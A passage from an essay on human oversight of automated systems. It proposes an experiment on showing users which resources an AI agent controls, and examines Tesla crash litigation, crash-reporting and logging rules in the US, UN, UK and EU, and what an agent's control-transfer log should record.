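An experiment could test whether the protocol helps. Each participant would supervise an agent for an hour while it used a mailbox, a payment account and a spreadsheet to handle invoices for a simulated company. Control of each resource would change several times, sometimes because of the participant's own actions and sometimes because of timeouts or side effects like those in current products. The session would also include long stretches without a change, so that participants couldn't do well by always guessing that control had changed.

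The experiment would vary two design choices independently, which makes four groups. Half the participants would see a single mode label, and the other half would see a separate line for each resource. Within each half, some would have to confirm every gain of authority and the others would not. This would show whether the display or the confirmation makes the difference.

The researchers would first measure whether the participant decides to pay an invoice. The invoice would fall due just after control of the payment account changed without the participant starting the change. A participant who is wrong about who controls the account may pay the invoice a second time or leave it unpaid. The researchers would not reveal the outcome until the end.

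The questions would begin only after that, because asking people who is in control teaches them to keep track of it. At unpredictable moments, the screen would go blank and the participant would say who could change each resource, what the agent could do with it without asking, and how sure she was. The first question has three possible answers (the agent, the participant or nobody), so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

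Suppose that 60% of people answer correctly with the single label, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. Counting one answer per person, each display needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.75-0.60)^2}\approx 150$$

participants, or 300 in all. Confirming can also turn into a habit, which takes longer than an hour, so some participants should return after a few weeks of daily use. If confirmations made people more confident without making more of their answers correct, that would be evidence of false assurance, and designers would do better to drop the extra step.

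## Recording who was in control, and who answers for it

Confirming a transfer of control leaves a record even when it makes nobody safer, and people use such records to argue about fault after an accident. In car crashes, the argument often depends on whether the automation was on at the moment of impact. That alone does little to establish fault, because control may have changed hands when it was already too late to avoid the crash.

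### Four seconds in Houston

On 18 August 2025, Justine Saint Amour was driving a Tesla Cybertruck on a Houston freeway. She says Full Self-Driving was on. The road forked on an overpass and curved right, but the truck went straight into a concrete barrier, according to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*. Her one-year-old child, in the back seat, was not hurt. Saint Amour injured her back, neck and wrist, and she is suing Tesla for more than $1 million.

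Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on 18 March 2026, "Logs show driver disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing." Tesla North's *Tesla Fights $1M Crash Lawsuit* (2026) presents this as shifting the blame to the driver. Her lawyer agrees that she switched the system off. According to Fox Business' *Video shows Cybertruck nearly drive mom and baby off overpass*, he says she did so because the truck was already failing to take the curve, and that by then it was too late to help.

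Whether four seconds was enough depends on how fast she was going and how soon she could brake. If the truck would reach the barrier $T$ seconds after the disengagement at a steady speed $v$, and full braking slows it at a rate $a$, the driver can stop in time only if she is braking fully within

$$t < T-\frac{v}{2a}$$

The published accounts give no speed. At an assumed 60 miles an hour, with typical dry-road braking of 7 metres per second squared, a driver with four seconds could wait about two seconds before braking and still stop in time. Electrek's view that four seconds is too short is therefore overconfident. But a driver who has just grabbed the wheel will probably try to steer round the curve first, and she could easily spend two seconds on that.

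The calculation also leaves out who put the truck on that course. If the software was steering when the truck missed the curve, Saint Amour took control of a vehicle that was already off course. The logs could help settle this, but they don't seem to be public.

### The 30-second rule

In the US, a company may have to report a crash even if the automation disengaged shortly before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. For Level 2 cars, the order covers crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash.

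The 30-second rule determines which crashes must be reported, not who was at fault. It covers a crash in which the driver took over calmly 25 seconds earlier and then made a mistake of his own. NHTSA's definition of "engaged" widens the rule further by including attempts to switch the system on that the car rejected.

That breadth makes the reports easy to misread. A Tesla Model 3 crashed at 104 miles an hour in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. Tesla's report listed the system as "Verified Engaged", which under NHTSA's definition may mean only that it was on earlier in the 30 seconds before the crash. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* concludes that the system was on. Local police first thought the driver had had a medical episode. As in the Katy crash, he may also have been pressing the accelerator.

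The written account of the crash might resolve this, but Tesla redacted it. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, and the written account. Electrek reports that Tesla redacts these in 99.9% of its reports. NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form for now and planned to make it a permanent regulation.

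### The Key Largo crash

Autopilot was off at impact in the crash that led to the best-known verdict against Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

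U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed. Control was split between McGee and the car:

| Part of the driving | Who had it before the crash |
|---|---|
| Speed | McGee. His foot on the accelerator overrode cruise control's 45 mph limit. |
| Steering | Autosteer, until Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact |
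| Braking for obstacles | Disputed. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. |
| Watching the road | McGee's job, but he was looking for his phone |

About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned that cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. When Autopilot shut off, the car displayed a visual alert but didn't record why it had shut off.

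With the same assumed braking, the formula gives a negative answer for Key Largo, because a car at 62 miles an hour needs about 55 metres to stop and only about 46 remained when Autopilot shut off. Even a driver who braked fully at that moment would have hit the Tahoe, though more slowly. The state of the system at impact is therefore almost no evidence of who could have prevented the crash.

McGee could have prevented the crash by acting earlier. He accepted that stopping at the sign was his job and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But he testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom relied on this expectation when she held that his admissions didn't automatically make him solely responsible.

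The plaintiffs also pointed to decisions Tesla had made long before the crash. The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on the road where the crash happened. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again.

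### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, who was not a defendant at the trial. The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla believed a pre-trial agreement limited what it owed to $172 million, and that the plaintiffs disputed this.

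Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court seems not to have decided it as of December 2026.

Business groups supporting Tesla make a serious argument that the company is being judged in hindsight. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that the plaintiffs identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It warns that companies will leave out safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

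The brief is weaker on who had control. According to the brief, McGee "overrode every safety feature" and was steering with one hand, which would mean he had taken over completely. According to the facts in Bloom's order, the car was steering while McGee pressed the accelerator. If he had taken over only the speed, it is easier to see how he could expect the car to handle the rest.

The jury almost didn't see some of the evidence because Tesla said it could not find key crash data. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired a hacker, who found it within minutes on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report that the data was marked for deletion and that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla's lawyer conceded that the company had been "clumsy" but denied hiding anything, according to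 ITC.ua. Whether or not Tesla hid the data, it is risky to leave the only usable record with a company that may have to pay because of it.

### What a Level 3 car must record

UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 lane-keeping car to keep a log of whether the human or the system was driving, separate from the event recorder that stores speed and braking around a crash. Each entry must include the date, the time to within a second, and a way to identify the software version.

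| Event | Reasons the log must distinguish |
|---|---|
| System switched on | None |
| System switched off | Off switch, steering, or braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel |
| Request to take over | Planned event, unplanned event, system failure, driver unavailable, driver absent or unbelted, or driver using a pedal |
| Car begins its own emergency or stopping manoeuvre | None |
| Collision or severe failure | None |

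This log would distinguish a driver who pressed the off switch from one who turned the wheel, which matters for accidental overrides, but it couldn't show whether the driver turned the wheel on purpose. The recorded times may also be too imprecise for a close case. If the log records whole seconds, two entries listed four seconds apart could be anywhere from just over three to just under five seconds apart. In the Houston calculation, the driver's margin could then be anywhere from about one second to about three.

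### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties responsibility to a period rather than to a single moment. The person in the driving seat of a self-driving car is the "user-in-charge", and the company that answers for how the car drives itself is the "authorised self-driving entity". A takeover request (a "transition demand" in the Act) starts a transition period.

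| Stage | What the car must do | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Drive safely and legally | The company, through regulatory penalties. The user is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. |
| During the transition period | Keep driving safely and legally | Still the company, unless the user takes control |
| After the period ends | Deal safely with a user who hasn't responded | The user, who loses the immunity even if she hasn't touched the controls |

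The period has to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. She remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance. A separate law from 2018 covers compensation. The insurer pays the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The case is harder when a user takes over early and crashes two seconds later. The ordinary offences apply because she was driving, but the standard is that of a careful and competent driver in the same circumstances, so a court could presumably consider that she had been driving for only two seconds.

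The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it depends on later regulations. The government planned to start with permits for pilot taxi and bus services and complete the regulations in the second half of 2027. The immunity for users therefore doesn't seem to be in force yet, and drivers of today's Level 2 cars wouldn't qualify for it anyway.

### What an agent's log needs

A log of an AI agent's commands shows what it did, but not who was entitled to do it. Reconstructing a transfer takes at least six kinds of entry. The invented database migration, in which the shop owner tried to take control from a lift, illustrates them:

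| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Holder | Agent until 17:30:00, nobody until 17:34, then the owner |
| Scope | Both databases until 18:00, with no deletion of old orders |
| Signal shown | The full text of the offer, the device, and when it appeared on the screen |
| Acknowledgement | "Take control", pressed at 17:24:00 and rejected at 17:31:10 |
| Version | Control number 7, then 8, then 9, plus the version of the agent's software |
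| Time | When each command was sent, when it arrived and when it took effect |

Both times for the acknowledgement matter. With only the phone's record, the owner would appear to have been in control from 17:24, and someone could blame her for leaving the shop closed until 17:30. With only the gateway's record, she would appear to have ignored the offer for 11 minutes. In fact, she answered after four minutes but didn't get control until 17:34.

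The log should record the wording of the request as well as the owner's approval. "Approved by owner" means little if the owner's screen showed only an unreadable command. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it, and both the company and the user should be able to get a copy.

Recording how long the owner looked at each request would help to show whether she had read it, but it would also let an employer monitor her all day. A more proportionate system would record only when each request appeared and when she answered, and would delete routine entries after a few months.

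### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 requires the system's design to let people understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. It also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automation. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

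Most of the agents described so far would fall outside these rules. A coding or shopping agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete a database or spend money, although an agent that ranks job applicants generally would be. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list transfers of control among the events to record. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who checked the results.

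The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Blame without a chance to act

A clear record of who had control protects both sides, because a driver can use it to show that the car was steering, and a manufacturer can use it to show that the driver's foot was on the accelerator. The record also gives whoever takes control a reason to be careful. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the Benavides award punishes Tesla for a crash in which the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver.

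A record of who had control is dangerous if it replaces asking what that person could do with that control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little control. If responsibility passed completely to the driver when the automation disengaged, a company would also benefit from automation that switched itself off just before a crash. The law shouldn't reward that design, though nothing in Bloom's order suggests that this is why Autopilot shut off at Key Largo.

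The same applies to approvals. A company that sends a worker hundreds of approval requests a day will have a record of her approving nearly everything its agent does. It could then blame her for a harmful command, even though its own design made careful review unrealistic.

A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could still have changed once they had control, and hold whoever made the earlier decisions responsible for those. McGee would still bear much of the blame, because he had a clear view for about 11 seconds and didn't look. Tesla would be responsible for allowing Autopilot on that road and for how it responded to his 23 strikeouts, if the courts ultimately find that those choices were defects and contributed to the crash.
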